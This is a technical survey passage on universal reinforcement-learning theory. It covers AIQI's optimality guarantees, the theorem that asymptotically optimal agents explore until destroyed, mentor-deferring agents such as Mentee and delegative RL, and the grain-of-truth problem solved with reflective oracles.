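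Because τ never shrinks, the loss from exploring doesn't either, so AIQI cannot be expected to become exactly optimal. Kim and Lee prove that for any chosen ε, a suitable version of AIQI has, with probability one, a shortfall of at most ε plus an error that vanishes over time. For ε = 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, acting at random on one step in a thousand and predicting returns over 66 steps is enough. Since AIQI learns each return only after those 66 steps, it uses 104 separate predictors in rotation. No deterministic policy can achieve this guarantee for any ε below 1/4, because of the gap in Lattimore and Hutter's construction.

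Because AIQI explores with constant probability, it keeps testing every short sequence of actions. With two actions and τ = 0.001, the probability of a run of three downs is at least 1 in 8 billion at any step. This bound is enough to prove a theorem about the limit, but not one about any realistic lifetime.

The theorem also needs a grain of truth, meaning that AIQI's class of predictors must contain the true distribution of its own returns. These returns depend on AIQI's later actions, which depend on its predictions. Kim and Lee meet this condition with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult the oracle. They also show that Self-AIXI, an earlier agent that predicts its own actions as well as its environment, has a similar guarantee if it explores at a constant rate.

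The agents' guarantees rest on different assumptions.

| Agent | Guarantee | Environments | Discounting | Computability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattimore and Hutter's agent | Weak optimality | All deterministic computable ones | Geometric | Uncomputable for this class |
| BayesExp | Weak optimality | Any countable class containing the true one | Horizon grows more slowly than age | Uncomputable for all computable environments |
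| Thompson sampling | Optimality in mean | Any countable class containing the true one | Any | Uncomputable for all computable environments |
| Inq | Strong optimality | All computable ones | Bounded horizon | Uncomputable, except for small classes such as finite ones |
| AIQI | Shortfall of at most ε in the limit | Any class for which it has a grain of truth | Geometric or faster | Requires a reflective oracle for broad classes |

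All five measure success from the agent's current history, so an agent that explores its way into a trap can still count as optimal.

### Learning from another policy's record

AIXI is self-optimizing whenever any policy is, so it can learn to act well from another policy's record if that record is informative enough. AIQI does not have this property. Kim and Lee prove this with an environment of short episodes. In a version with two actions and two steps per episode, taking action 1 twice gives a reward of 1 at the end. Taking action 1 and then action 2 gives 0, and starting with action 2 always gives 0.2.

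Suppose the record comes from a policy that often starts with action 1 but then repeats it only one time in ten. Starting with action 1 is then followed by an average reward of 0.1, and starting with action 2 by 0.2. AIQI predicts these averages correctly and starts the next episode with action 2, although it could earn a reward of 1 by taking action 1 twice. The average for action 1 is low only because the other policy rarely repeated it. An agent with a model of the environment would learn from the same record that taking action 1 twice gives a reward of 1.

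## Agents that explore enough to be destroyed

Inq and the other asymptotically optimal agents succeed in the limit because they never stop exploring. In an environment with traps, this exploration can destroy them. Cohen and colleagues proved that an agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment will, with probability one, either destroy itself or lose the ability to do so. The only exception is an environment that offers nearly perfect reward forever.

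### What the theorem covers

The theorem applies to any event, not only destruction. An event is accessible infinitely often if some situation keeps recurring from which a fixed plan of k steps would always bring the event about with probability at least ε. A program must be able to recognise the situation and compute the plan. If no such situation and plan exist, the event has become inaccessible.

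The exception is the "No Heaven" assumption, which requires the agent's value in the true environment to stay a positive distance below 1 in the long run. The agent may still receive a reward of 1 infinitely often, but not throughout nearly all of its effective horizon.

Under this assumption, every event either happens to a strongly optimal agent or becomes inaccessible to it. Cohen and colleagues apply this to the event "the agent gets destroyed". They leave destruction undefined, because the theorem holds whether it means a reward of 0 forever or observations that no longer depend on the agent's actions. If destruction becomes inaccessible, they call the agent incapacitated. An advanced agent that has no means of destroying itself has probably lost most of its other abilities too, so they compare it to a patient in a mental hospital that doesn't allow pens.

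### Why the agent must try everything

The proof rests on the "try everything" lemma. If a recognisable situation recurs forever, then with probability one a strongly optimal agent will infinitely often follow any given computable plan from that situation for any given number of steps.

Suppose a safe lever always pays 1/2. Each pull of a red lever pays 0 and has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, after which every reward is 0. Could a strongly optimal agent survive by pulling the red lever n times and never again?

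Let ν be an environment that is identical to the true one until the agent pulls the red lever for the (n+1)th time, and gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on. Like the environments in the earlier proofs, ν is computable. If the agent stops after n pulls, it sees the same history in ν as in the true environment, and its value in ν is at most 1/2, although one more pull would be worth 1. Its shortfall in ν then never drops below 1/2, which contradicts strong optimality, so no pull can be the last.

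The argument extends to longer plans by induction. Suppose the agent follows a plan for m − 1 steps infinitely often but completes the mth step only n times. In the new ν, heaven begins when the agent completes the mth step once more. Each time the agent has taken m − 1 steps, it is one action away from a value of 1, but it does not take that action. By the No Heaven assumption, its own value is then below 1 by a margin that does not vanish. This happens infinitely often, which again contradicts strong optimality in ν.

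If the safe lever always gave a reward of 1, the agent could get no higher reward in ν and the proof would fail. Cohen and colleagues note that designers could arrange this by giving the agent nearly maximal reward forever. An agent that recognised this could stop exploring, but that would effectively freeze its policy.

### From repeated attempts to destruction

If destruction stays accessible, the agent follows the destructive plan infinitely often. Each non-overlapping attempt succeeds with probability at least ε, whatever happened before, so the probability of surviving n such attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. In the lever example, the agent has about a 50% chance of surviving 69 pulls and a 1% chance of surviving 459.

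Exploring less and less often only delays the agent's destruction. If the agent pulls the red lever with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, it has about a 22% chance of surviving 1,000 steps and a 0.1% chance of surviving 10,000. With probability 1/t, it pulls the lever only about 14 times in its first million steps and has an 87% chance of surviving them. It is still certain to be destroyed eventually, but the theorem does not determine when.

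The version for weakly optimal agents requires the situation to recur regularly, meaning that the share of steps on which it occurs does not fall to zero. The conclusion is that the event happens or stops being regularly accessible. If the red lever worked only at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, a weakly optimal agent could ignore it, because losses at those steps would not affect its average.

The weak version also needs a limit on the length of the plan. The published proof shows that a weakly optimal agent cannot be one step short of heaven on a fixed share of its steps. The proof's next claim, that this happens only finitely often, does not follow. Suppose "up" gives a reward of 1/2, "down" gives 0, the discount factor is 0.9, and eight downs in a row would lead to heaven. Before the first down, that run is worth at most 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, so an agent that keeps taking up is already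 optimal. The agent has a shortfall only when it is partway through a run, and it can make those moments so rare that its average shortfall tends to zero without ever completing eight downs. The result holds for up to seven downs in this example, and for plans of any length if the horizon grows without limit, because a fixed delay then barely reduces the value of heaven.

### What the usual standards hide

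A destroyed agent still counts as asymptotically optimal, because no action could improve on its current value of 0. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, object that this standard measures regret relative to the agent's own past errors. It does not account for whether a better policy would have avoided the trap.

Most theory avoids the problem by assuming an ergodic environment, in which nothing can destroy the agent. The theorem gives a reason for this assumption, since the prospects without it are poor. But Cohen and colleagues argue that algorithms built on the assumption are less relevant to the real world. An algorithm designed for one kind of random noise often does only slightly worse with another, but one designed for ergodic environments may fail catastrophically in a real environment.

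*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes another common way to handle traps, which is to divide the agent's life into episodes. Either the environment resets after each episode, or the analyst counts only the loss that the latest episode adds, taking all earlier mistakes as given. Kosoy considers this approach unacceptable for an expensive spacecraft or surgery, unless a simulation can reproduce every relevant detail of the real task.

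A reader of Cohen's forum post about the theorem, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, asked why not simply prefer a Bayes-optimal agent, which can decide that exploring is no longer worth the risk. Cohen replied that such an agent balances learning and safety better than an asymptotically optimal one, but not necessarily correctly, because the balance depends on its prior.

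Another reader objected that the theorem covers universes whose laws of physics change tomorrow, and that ours is not one of them. The proof depends on such environments, since ν behaves normally for n attempts and then changes. An agent that gave them no weight could stop exploring sooner, but it would lose its guarantee in all computable environments. Cohen answered that an agent facing more realistic kinds of uncertainty must still choose between giving up knowledge and risking destruction.

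An agent can also avoid traps by planning for the worst case. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tests this in a "trap bandit", a lever problem in which the world is either safe or risky. The worst-case planner does not assign probabilities to the two cases and chooses the action with the best guaranteed value. In a relatively safe setting, it had much higher regret than ordinary Bayesian agents.

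### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose a weaker guarantee, that the agent eventually does at least as well as a mentor. Their agent, Mentee, never explores by itself. At each step, it either lets the mentor choose the action or takes the Bayes-optimal action under its mixture. It has one prior over environments and another over the mentor's possible policies, and it updates the second only when the mentor acts.

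Mentee defers more often when it expects to learn more. Let G(m, k) be the amount of information that, k steps ago, it expected to gain from m steps of mentoring. Information here means the change in its beliefs about both the environment and the mentor. The probability of deferring is

β = Σ 1/(m²(m+1)) · min(1, η · G(m, k)/m), summed over all m ≥ 1 and all k from 0 to m − 1,

where η is a constant that controls how readily the agent defers. If η is 0.1 and one step of mentoring promises one bit of information, the term for m = 1 adds 0.05 to the probability. If every term reached its cap, the sum would be exactly 1. The terms with k above 0 keep the probability up for several steps after a longer demonstration has looked informative, so that the mentor has a chance to complete it.

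Mentee's probability of deferring goes to zero for the same reason that Inq's probability of exploring does. Both of Mentee's priors have finite entropy, so it has only a finite amount of information to gain.

Mentee's predictions therefore become accurate, both about its own policy and about what the mentor would achieve. Mentee chooses the policy with the higher predicted value, so in the limit its true value is at least the mentor's. Unlike an agent that only imitates, it may do better than the mentor.

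The theorem does not guarantee safety, because Mentee can still enter a trap while maximising reward if it wrongly expects a good result. The theorem also compares Mentee with a mentor who takes over from Mentee's current history. If Mentee is already in a trap, the mentor would do no better there, so the comparison does not count the loss from entering it.

### Mentee in a maze with traps

Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee in a 10-by-10 maze built with Aslanides's software. Reward dispensers, at least five moves from the start, gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. Each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap, which gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random.

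Mentee received more reward on average over 20 runs than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and the mentor. The other three learning agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on 6.7% of its steps (± 2.5 percentage points).

The experiment's conditions favored Mentee, because its mentor had perfect knowledge of the danger and its prior included the mentor's policy, along with every other policy that picks at random from some set of directions in each cell. The experiment shows that a mentor who is useless at finding reward can still make a learner much better, but it does not test a mentor who makes mistakes or whose policy is missing from the prior.

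### Counting the trap as a loss

Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning also lets an advisor act for the agent, but it measures regret against an optimal policy followed from the start of the agent's life, so the regret includes all the reward lost by falling into a trap.

The agent considers N hypotheses, each of which describes both a finite Markov decision process and the advisor's policy in it. The advisor must be "sane" under every hypothesis, meaning that it never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and that it takes a long-term optimal action with probability above some fixed ε. The agent uses a form of Thompson sampling, but it takes an action only if, under every hypothesis it still considers, the advisor might take that action too. Otherwise it delegates to the advisor. It permanently discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

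This solves the heaven and hell problem with one delegation. If action 1 leads to heaven under one hypothesis and to hell under the other, the agent cannot confirm that either action is safe, so it lets the advisor act. A sane advisor takes action 1 only if it leads to heaven, so the agent learns from the advisor's choice which environment it is in, without risk.

Kosoy proved a bound on the agent's regret per step that shrinks in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4) as the discount factor γ approaches 1, while the number of delegations grows like (1 − γ)^(−1/4). Planning 10,000 times further ahead cuts the bound to a tenth and allows about ten times as many delegations. The agent can also do much better than its advisor. For example, in a bandit problem, where no action is a trap, an advisor that acts at random still counts as sane.

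The result requires finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions, and the bound grows with N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses, this factor is 1,000, and offsetting it needs an effective horizon on the order of 10¹² steps.

### How much help is enough

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in the worst case, an agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe if the share of steps on which it asks its mentor for help goes to zero, even if the mentor would never cause one. This holds even when the agent can apply what it learns to similar situations.

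In this construction, each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and the other carries a small risk that peaks in the middle of the section. Knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help identify it in any other. With 10,000 sections, a million steps, 1,000 questions and a peak risk of 1 in 20,000, the agent never asks about at least 9,000 sections, and it guesses wrong in about half of them. Each mistake carries little risk, but the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is only about 1 in 77,000.

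The construction uses mentors whose behaviour becomes more intricate as the agent's lifetime grows. If the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity, and the sequence of situations meets a matching technical condition, both the total added risk of catastrophe and the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor go to zero. The algorithm follows what it has learned in familiar situations. It asks whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action the algorithm is considering.

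The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this to Markov decision processes with traps and infinitely many states. It compares the agent's total reward with that of a mentor who starts in the same state but acts separately, so regret again includes the full loss from falling into a trap. Regret and the number of questions both grow at most like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. For T of one million, the bound per step falls to about 3% of its initial size if n is 1, but only to 53% if n is 10. The agent must also measure distances between states perfectly.

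### Making the agent afraid of novelty

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) return to general environments and try to make the optimising part of the agent safe as well. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a large negative reward, −L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent can gain little by trying something new but could lose a great deal. If L is 99, a 2% chance of receiving −99 forever lowers the value of an otherwise perfect plan to −1. When the best value the agent can expect falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over until that value recovers.

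The dogmatic prior used the threat of hell to make an agent follow an arbitrary policy. Ebtekar and Cohen use the same threat to keep an agent to what it and its mentors have already done. They proved that if a short program can recognise an event, the optimising policy will not cause that event before a mentor has. This guarantee may not cover dangers that only a long program can recognise.

At step t, the agent also hands control to a randomly chosen mentor with probability t^(−1/3), for a period that slowly lengthens. Its regret against the best mentor grows more slowly than time. But with a discount factor of 0.99, this schedule leaves mentors in control about 70% of the time around step one million, and their share doesn't fall to a tenth until around step 50 billion. As with Mentee, the comparison starts from the agent's own history.

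| Agent | Compared with | Measured from | Environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentee | Its mentor | The agent's current history | All computable ones |
| Delegative reinforcement learning | An optimal policy | The start | Finitely many finite Markov decision processes |
| Asking in unfamiliar states (2025) | Its mentor | The start | Markov decision processes in which similar states call for similar actions |
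| Golden Handcuffs | The best of its mentors | The agent's current history | Any countable class containing the true one |

### When the mentor or the model is wrong

All four agents rely on the mentor to avoid traps. The mentor doesn't have to recognise every danger, since it may avoid a harmful sequence of actions just because the sequence is complicated and unfamiliar. But the mentor can also make mistakes, and the risk accumulates with each deferral. Suppose Mentee deferred at the rate seen in the maze, and each mentored step carried a 1 in 1,000 risk of destroying the agent. Over 10,000 steps, the mentor would have about a 49% chance of destroying it. The theorem does not rule out infinitely many deferrals, and if there are infinitely many, any fixed risk per deferral is eventually fatal, as it was with the red lever.

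The Bayesian agents also need the truth in their prior. Mentee's bound on exploration has the prior weight of the true environment and the mentor's true policy in its denominator, so it sets no limit if that weight is zero. Kosoy's agent would consider an action safe and take it without asking if every remaining hypothesis wrongly implied that the advisor might take that action.

A real system would only approximate the Bayesian mixture. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) shows that a predictor can be accurate on average in training and still be badly wrong in rare environments or after actions that the training data seldom include. An agent that plans with such a predictor tends to choose those actions if the predictor overrates them. Suwandi derives a more cautious threshold that preserves every deferral the ideal agent would make, but also gives an example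 where an approximate agent defers at the right times and still fails to avoid the events that the ideal agent avoids.

Mentee's proof, like Inq's, requires a bounded horizon. Kosoy's result covers increasingly patient agents, but each new discount factor requires a new setting of the algorithm, so no single agent has the guarantee for every discount factor.

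## Opponents as capable as the agent: the grain-of-truth problem

Most of the guarantees so far need a grain of truth, meaning that the agent's prior gives positive weight to the environment it is in. This is hard to arrange when the environment contains another learner. The other learner acts on its predictions of the agent, so the agent's hypotheses have to include players that predict the agent and reason as well as it does.

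### Two learners playing matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher gets a reward of 1 if the pennies match, and the mismatcher gets it if they differ. They play forever and see each other's choices after each round. Suppose each assumes that the other is tossing a coin with a fixed but unknown bias, and considers every bias equally likely at first. After seeing k heads in n rounds, a player expects heads next with probability (k+1)/(n+2).

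If both show heads when they are indifferent, the matcher shows heads in each of the first three rounds, while the mismatcher shows heads once and then tails twice. In the fourth round, the mismatcher expects heads with probability 4/5, so it shows tails. The matcher expects tails with probability 3/5, so it also shows tails and wins. The matcher was certain to show tails, but the mismatcher had given this a probability of only 1/5.

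Each player works out the better reply to the other's record and plays it with certainty instead of tossing a coin, so its real strategy is not among those its opponent considers possible. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Nachbar (2003) compares this to each player being certain that it is more sophisticated than its opponent. In *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents*, Foster and Young (2001) note that the long-run frequencies in such games still approach those that game theory predicts. Each player shows heads about half the time, but the players' forecasts for the next round stay wrong.

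### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others. In a single round of matching pennies, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to show heads with probability 1/2. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player could gain more than ε by changing only their own strategy.

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players can learn to play an approximate Nash equilibrium. Their players repeat the same game forever, know their own payoffs and see every action. Each maximises its expected discounted reward under its own beliefs, which give positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. Then, for every ε > 0, with probability one there is a time after which play closely resembles that of an ε-Nash equilibrium.

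As with Solomonoff's predictor, the positive prior weight limits each player's total excess surprise, so the player's forecasts become accurate. Players who respond optimally to accurate forecasts of each other are close to equilibrium.

### A class small enough to work

The theorem's condition can be met in the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each cooperate or defect. Both get 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 1 and the other gets 0. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, consider the class of strategies π₀, π₁, π₂, …, π∞. Strategy πₜ cooperates until step t or until the opponent defects, then defects forever. Strategy π∞ cooperates unless the opponent defects, then defects forever. Strategies that punish a single defection forever are called grim triggers.

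A player who considers only these strategies always has a best response among them. Once either player has defected, every strategy in the class defects forever, so the best reply is to defect as well. Before that, the player only has to choose when to defect first, and each choice corresponds to one of the πₜ. For example, a player who was sure that its opponent would defect at step 50 would play π₄₉ and defect at step 49.

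Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and a player thinks its opponent will either defect at the next step or never defect unprovoked. Defecting now is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.2/0.1 = 2.8 in either case. Cooperating is worth 6 if the opponent never defects, and about 2.2 if it defects at the next step. The player therefore defects now only if it thinks the opponent is at least 85% likely to defect at the next step.

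Two such players have a grain of truth about each other if their priors give every strategy positive weight. They end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever. Both outcomes are equilibria, but mutual cooperation gives three times as much reward per step.

The theorem concerns only the course of play, so the players may still be wrong about what would happen if they acted differently. Two players might cooperate forever because each believes the other would punish a defection, when in fact both would forgive it. Neither is playing a best response to the other's real strategy, but they act just as they would in an equilibrium where the threats are real.

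The example is also fragile, because it fails if the class includes tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last action. Against tit for tat, a player can restore cooperation after a defection by cooperating once at a loss, and no strategy in the class does this. Leike and colleagues see this as typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environments it considers.

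### Evil twins

Nachbar showed in 1997, and more generally in the 2003 paper (published in a journal in 2005), that in many games no class of strategies can have all of several desirable properties. Learnability requires that whenever both players use strategies from the class, each learns to predict the other. Caution and symmetry require the class to contain simple variants of its strategies, such as one that swaps heads and tails, and to treat the two players alike. Purity requires that for every randomising strategy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic one that takes only actions the original plays with at least some fixed probability. Consistency requires the class to contain, for each player, a nearly best response to that player's beliefs.

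The conflict appears in matching pennies. Suppose the matcher plays s, which can be any deterministic strategy in the class. By caution and symmetry, the matcher must consider it possible that the mismatcher will always show the opposite of what s shows. Nachbar calls this strategy the evil twin of s. Against it, the matcher loses every round and, by learnability, eventually expects to lose. Tossing a fair coin would then win half the time, so s is not optimal after these losses. Since the matcher considered them possible from the start, s is not a best response to its beliefs.

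Purity extends the argument to random strategies. If a random strategy falls short of the optimum by at most ε, then a deterministic strategy that uses only its more likely actions falls short by at most ε/((1 − γ)q), where γ is the discount factor and q is the lowest probability the random strategy gives those actions. For γ = 0.9 and q = 0.4, this bound is 25ε. So if there were a nearly optimal random strategy, there would also be a nearly optimal deterministic one, which the evil twins rule out.

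The result holds for every discount factor if the highest payoff a player can guarantee itself with a fixed action is less than the lowest payoff its opponent can limit it to. In matching pennies, the first value is 0 and the second is 1/2. For sufficiently short-sighted players, the result holds if neither player has an action that is always at least as good as every other. Defecting is always better within a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, so that game meets neither condition and the grim-trigger example does not contradict the theorem.

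Limiting the class by complexity does not help. The classes of strategies with a fixed memory length, strategies a finite automaton can carry out, and strategies a computer with a source of random numbers can carry out all satisfy caution, symmetry and purity, so none of them is consistent in matching pennies. Nachbar concludes that players can be both good predictors and optimal only if something like an equilibrium is already built into their beliefs.

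Norman (2022) argues that learnability is a stronger condition than necessary, because convergence to equilibrium requires only that players can learn to predict optimal play. This weaker condition is compatible with consistency in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games, in which players want to match each other's choices.

### When nobody is exactly indifferent

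Foster and Young assume that each player's payoffs are slightly uncertain and known only to that player, but they place no restrictions on the players' beliefs or learning rules.

In their version of matching pennies, the winner receives a treat that depends on which sides the pennies show. If the players predict each other well, they cannot both be certain what to show, because the one about to lose would switch. At least one must therefore randomise. But a perfectly rational player randomises only if both sides have exactly the same expected payoff.

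Suppose that after ten rounds the mismatcher expects its opponent to show heads with probability 0.127. It wins a coke if it shows tails and its opponent shows heads, and a bag of chips if it shows heads and its opponent shows tails. Leaving aside the treats it must buy when it loses, it is indifferent only if it values a coke exactly 0.873/0.127, or about 6.87, times as much as the chips. Ten rounds have about a million possible histories, so at most about a million ratios could make it indifferent. If its tastes come from a continuous range of real numbers, the probability of hitting one of these ratios is zero, and the same is true after any number of rounds.

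This argument works for players who care only about the current round. Far-sighted players could in principle settle into a predictable pattern without randomising. Foster and Young rule this out for two-player games in which one side's gain is nearly the other's loss and every equilibrium uses every action. A predictable player in such a game could be exploited, so two good predictors would both have to randomise for many rounds in a row. The payoffs that allow this also have probability zero. With probability one, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play does not approach a Nash equilibrium.

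The theorem assumes perfect rationality. A player that ignored differences of a millionth in expected reward would be free to randomise.

### AIXI is missing from its own hypotheses

AIXI considers only environments that a program can compute or approximate from below. AIXI is uncomputable, so no program can simulate an opponent that runs it. A program that can approximate every probability from below can also compute them to any precision if they add up to 1, so no program can approximate this opponent from below either. An AIXI that plays against another AIXI therefore has no grain of truth, meaning that the true environment is not among those it considers, and AIXI's convergence theorems do not apply.

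In matching pennies, two Bayesian players cannot both have a grain of truth if they know the rules, care only about the next reward and break ties in a fixed way. One of them loses each round. The loser chose the side it thought at least as likely to win, so it gave its opponent's actual choice a probability of at most 1/2, which means at least one bit of surprise. The players' combined surprise therefore grows by at least one bit per round, whereas it would stay below a constant if each had a grain of truth.

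Adding AIXI to the class of environments does not solve the problem, because the Bayes-optimal agent for the enlarged class is a different agent and may again lie outside the class, as happened on a small scale with tit for tat. The class of all strategies contains every best response, but it is too large for a prior to give each member positive weight. The difficulty is to find a class between these two that is rich but still contains its own Bayes-optimal agents.

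### An oracle that can answer questions about itself

In 2015, Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced a tool for this, the reflective oracle, which AIQI also relies on. It answers questions of the form "Does program T, given input x, output 1 with probability greater than p?" It must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, it may give either answer or choose at random. T may itself consult the oracle.

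An ordinary oracle cannot correctly answer whether a program is more likely to output 1 than 0 if the program queries the oracle and then does the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 0, and if it always answers no, the program always outputs 1, so both answers are wrong.

Suppose a program asks a reflective oracle whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The oracle says yes with probability 1/2, so the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, the one case in which the oracle may randomise. No other probability of saying yes is consistent. If the oracle said yes with probability 0.6, the program would output 1 with probability 0.4, and the oracle would have to say no every time. If the program asked about a threshold of 0.3 instead, the oracle would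 have to say yes with probability 0.7.

One can narrow down any program's output probability without running the program, by asking the oracle about 1/2, then 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Some programs run forever and output nothing. The oracle can divide their missing probability between 0 and 1 in any way consistent with its answers about all other programs. Every program therefore defines a proper probability distribution, and one can list all these distributions, although one cannot list all and only the computable ones.

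Some set of answers is consistent for all programs at once, by a generalisation of the fixed-point theorem that John Nash used to prove that equilibria exist. The oracle does not solve the halting problem, since its random answers hide too much information.

### From the oracle to a grain of truth

The new class contains every policy that a program can carry out using random numbers and one particular reflective oracle. It includes all computable policies, because a program need not consult the oracle. It must also contain best responses to its members.

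With the oracle, a program can calculate the value of each action to any precision, but this is not enough to choose the best one. If two actions are tied, no finite amount of precision will reveal it, and a program that waited to find out would never act. Leike and colleagues therefore define a program that outputs 1 with probability

(V(heads) − V(tails) + 1)/2,

where V is the optimal value after each action. The player asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2 and shows heads if the answer is yes. If heads is worth 0.7 and tails 0.6, the probability is 0.55, so the answer is always yes. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may randomise, which costs the player nothing.

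Suppose each player of matching pennies uses a program that plays the best response to the other's program. If the programs tried to simulate each other, they would never finish. If they ask the oracle instead, it cannot answer that the matcher is more likely to show heads, because the mismatcher would then show tails and the matcher would want to show tails too. The only consistent answers are random ones that make both players show heads with probability 1/2. This is the Nash equilibrium, although each player only chooses a best action.

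These players know each other's programs. A player that does not know its opponent needs a prior over the whole class, which it can express as a mixture policy ζ. For every policy π in the class, ζ gives each sequence of actions at least w(π) times the probability that π gives it, where w(π) is the prior weight of π. If the weights add up to 1, ζ is their weighted average of the policies. The usual universal weights add up to less than 1, and a program can only approximate them from below. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) handles this case with a program that queries the oracle about its own output probabilities and uses the answers to fill in the missing weight.

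The mixture therefore belongs to the class. A player that uses ζ to predict its opponent also has a best response in the class. An opponent that also uses ζ gives this response positive weight, so both players have a grain of truth.

### What the two papers proved

The 2016 paper constructed a class of environments based on a reflective oracle and proved that the class contains Bayes-optimal agents for every prior that a program can approximate from below. It also proved that a program can approach some reflective oracles in the limit, and showed that Thompson sampling leads players who do not know the game to equilibrium.

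Leike and colleagues wrote that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem immediately applies to Bayesian players in this class. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2016 paper, say that the earlier version neither proved this nor explicitly built the required class of policies. Kalai and Lehrer's players have separate beliefs about each opponent's strategy, so a mixture over whole environments does not quite satisfy the theorem's assumptions. The later paper supplies the class and the mixture ζ, and shows that Bayesian players who use ζ converge in any computable repeated game they know.

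The later paper also corrects the 2016 paper's claim that players must know their opponents are Bayesian, which turns out to be unnecessary. However, the 2016 paper described the outcome as every player using a nearly best response, while Wyeth and colleagues claim only that play comes to resemble an ε-Nash equilibrium. They also extend reflective oracles from two possible outputs to any finite number, with separate sets for actions and observations.

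In matching pennies with a discount factor close to 0, the result means that both players end up showing heads about half the time in a way neither can predict. This is consistent with a Bayesian player always having a deterministic best response, because that policy need not belong to the class, and a player that used it would be outside its opponent's hypotheses.

### How the construction avoids the impossibility results

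The class of oracle-computable policies is not pure in Nachbar's sense. One can turn any random policy that is computable without an oracle into a deterministic one by estimating its probabilities and always choosing an action with a probability of at least, say, 40%. This procedure may fail for policies that use an oracle, because the estimates can themselves be random.

Wyeth and colleagues give a random policy with no deterministic substitute. They number all the programs. At step t, the policy queries the oracle for the action that program t would take after the current history, then takes the opposite action. Any deterministic policy in the class is some program on this list, say number 500. At step 500, the random policy has zero probability of taking the same action as that program, so the program cannot be the substitute that purity requires.

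For matching pennies, the classes compare as follows.

| Class of strategies | Learnability | Caution and symmetry | Purity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins of every fixed bias | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A fair coin only | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| All computable strategies | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| All oracle-computable strategies | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Foster and Young's theorem does not apply to the games that Wyeth and colleagues consider, which all have computable payoffs. The theorem lets payoffs be any real numbers in an interval and allows exceptions of probability zero. There are only countably many programs, so the computable numbers together have probability zero, and games with computable payoffs fall within the exception. Any finite decimal is computable, so the exception covers every game a computer could store.

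The players must still be exactly indifferent when they randomise. Wyeth and colleagues explain that the oracle can make them indifferent because it determines how to complete the programs in the mixture ζ that never halt. This lets it adjust the players' beliefs until both actions have equal values. In Foster and Young's argument, nothing makes the beliefs fit the payoffs in this way.

### When the players do not know the game

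A grain of truth does not guarantee that Bayes-optimal players will learn to respond well to each other in a game they do not know. Leike and colleagues give an example in which two players are unaware that they are playing matching pennies. The matcher repeats the pattern heads, heads, tails, and the mismatcher always shows heads, so the matcher wins two thirds of the rounds. Either player could win every round by responding to the other's pattern. But with suitable dogmatic priors, each believes that deviating from its own pattern will probably lead to hell, where it would never be rewarded again, so both keep repeating their patterns forever.

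A mismatcher that knew the rules could not be trapped like this, because it would know that flipping a fair coin wins half the rounds against any opponent, more than the third it is getting.

Thompson sampling removes the problem because it is asymptotically optimal in mean in any countable class that contains the true environment. For each player, the game and the other players together form one environment, which belongs to the oracle-based class. If all players use Thompson sampling over that class, the probability that each is playing within ε of a best response tends to 1 for every ε > 0. This holds even if the game is not repeated and the players do not know at first that anyone else exists.

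This equilibrium is weaker than the one informed players reach. The players do not learn what would happen after histories they never see, so their policies after those histories may be poor.

The players also give up Bayes-optimality, which Kalai and Lehrer's players keep. Wyeth and colleagues prove that the method stays within the class only for priors whose weights add up to 1. The usual universal weights add up to less than 1, so a player that tried to draw an environment might not get one.

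### The cost of sharing an oracle

All players must consult the same reflective oracle, and many exist. Suppose two drivers approach each other and are safe if both keep left or both keep right. Each runs a program that plays the best response to the other's program. An oracle's answers can consistently put both drivers on the left or both on the right. If the drivers consult different oracles, one may keep left and the other right, each expecting the other to choose the same side. Requiring a shared oracle therefore assumes that the coordination problem is already solved.

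Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify for players in general. They suggest it may be more reasonable for people with a common culture or for parts of a single mind.

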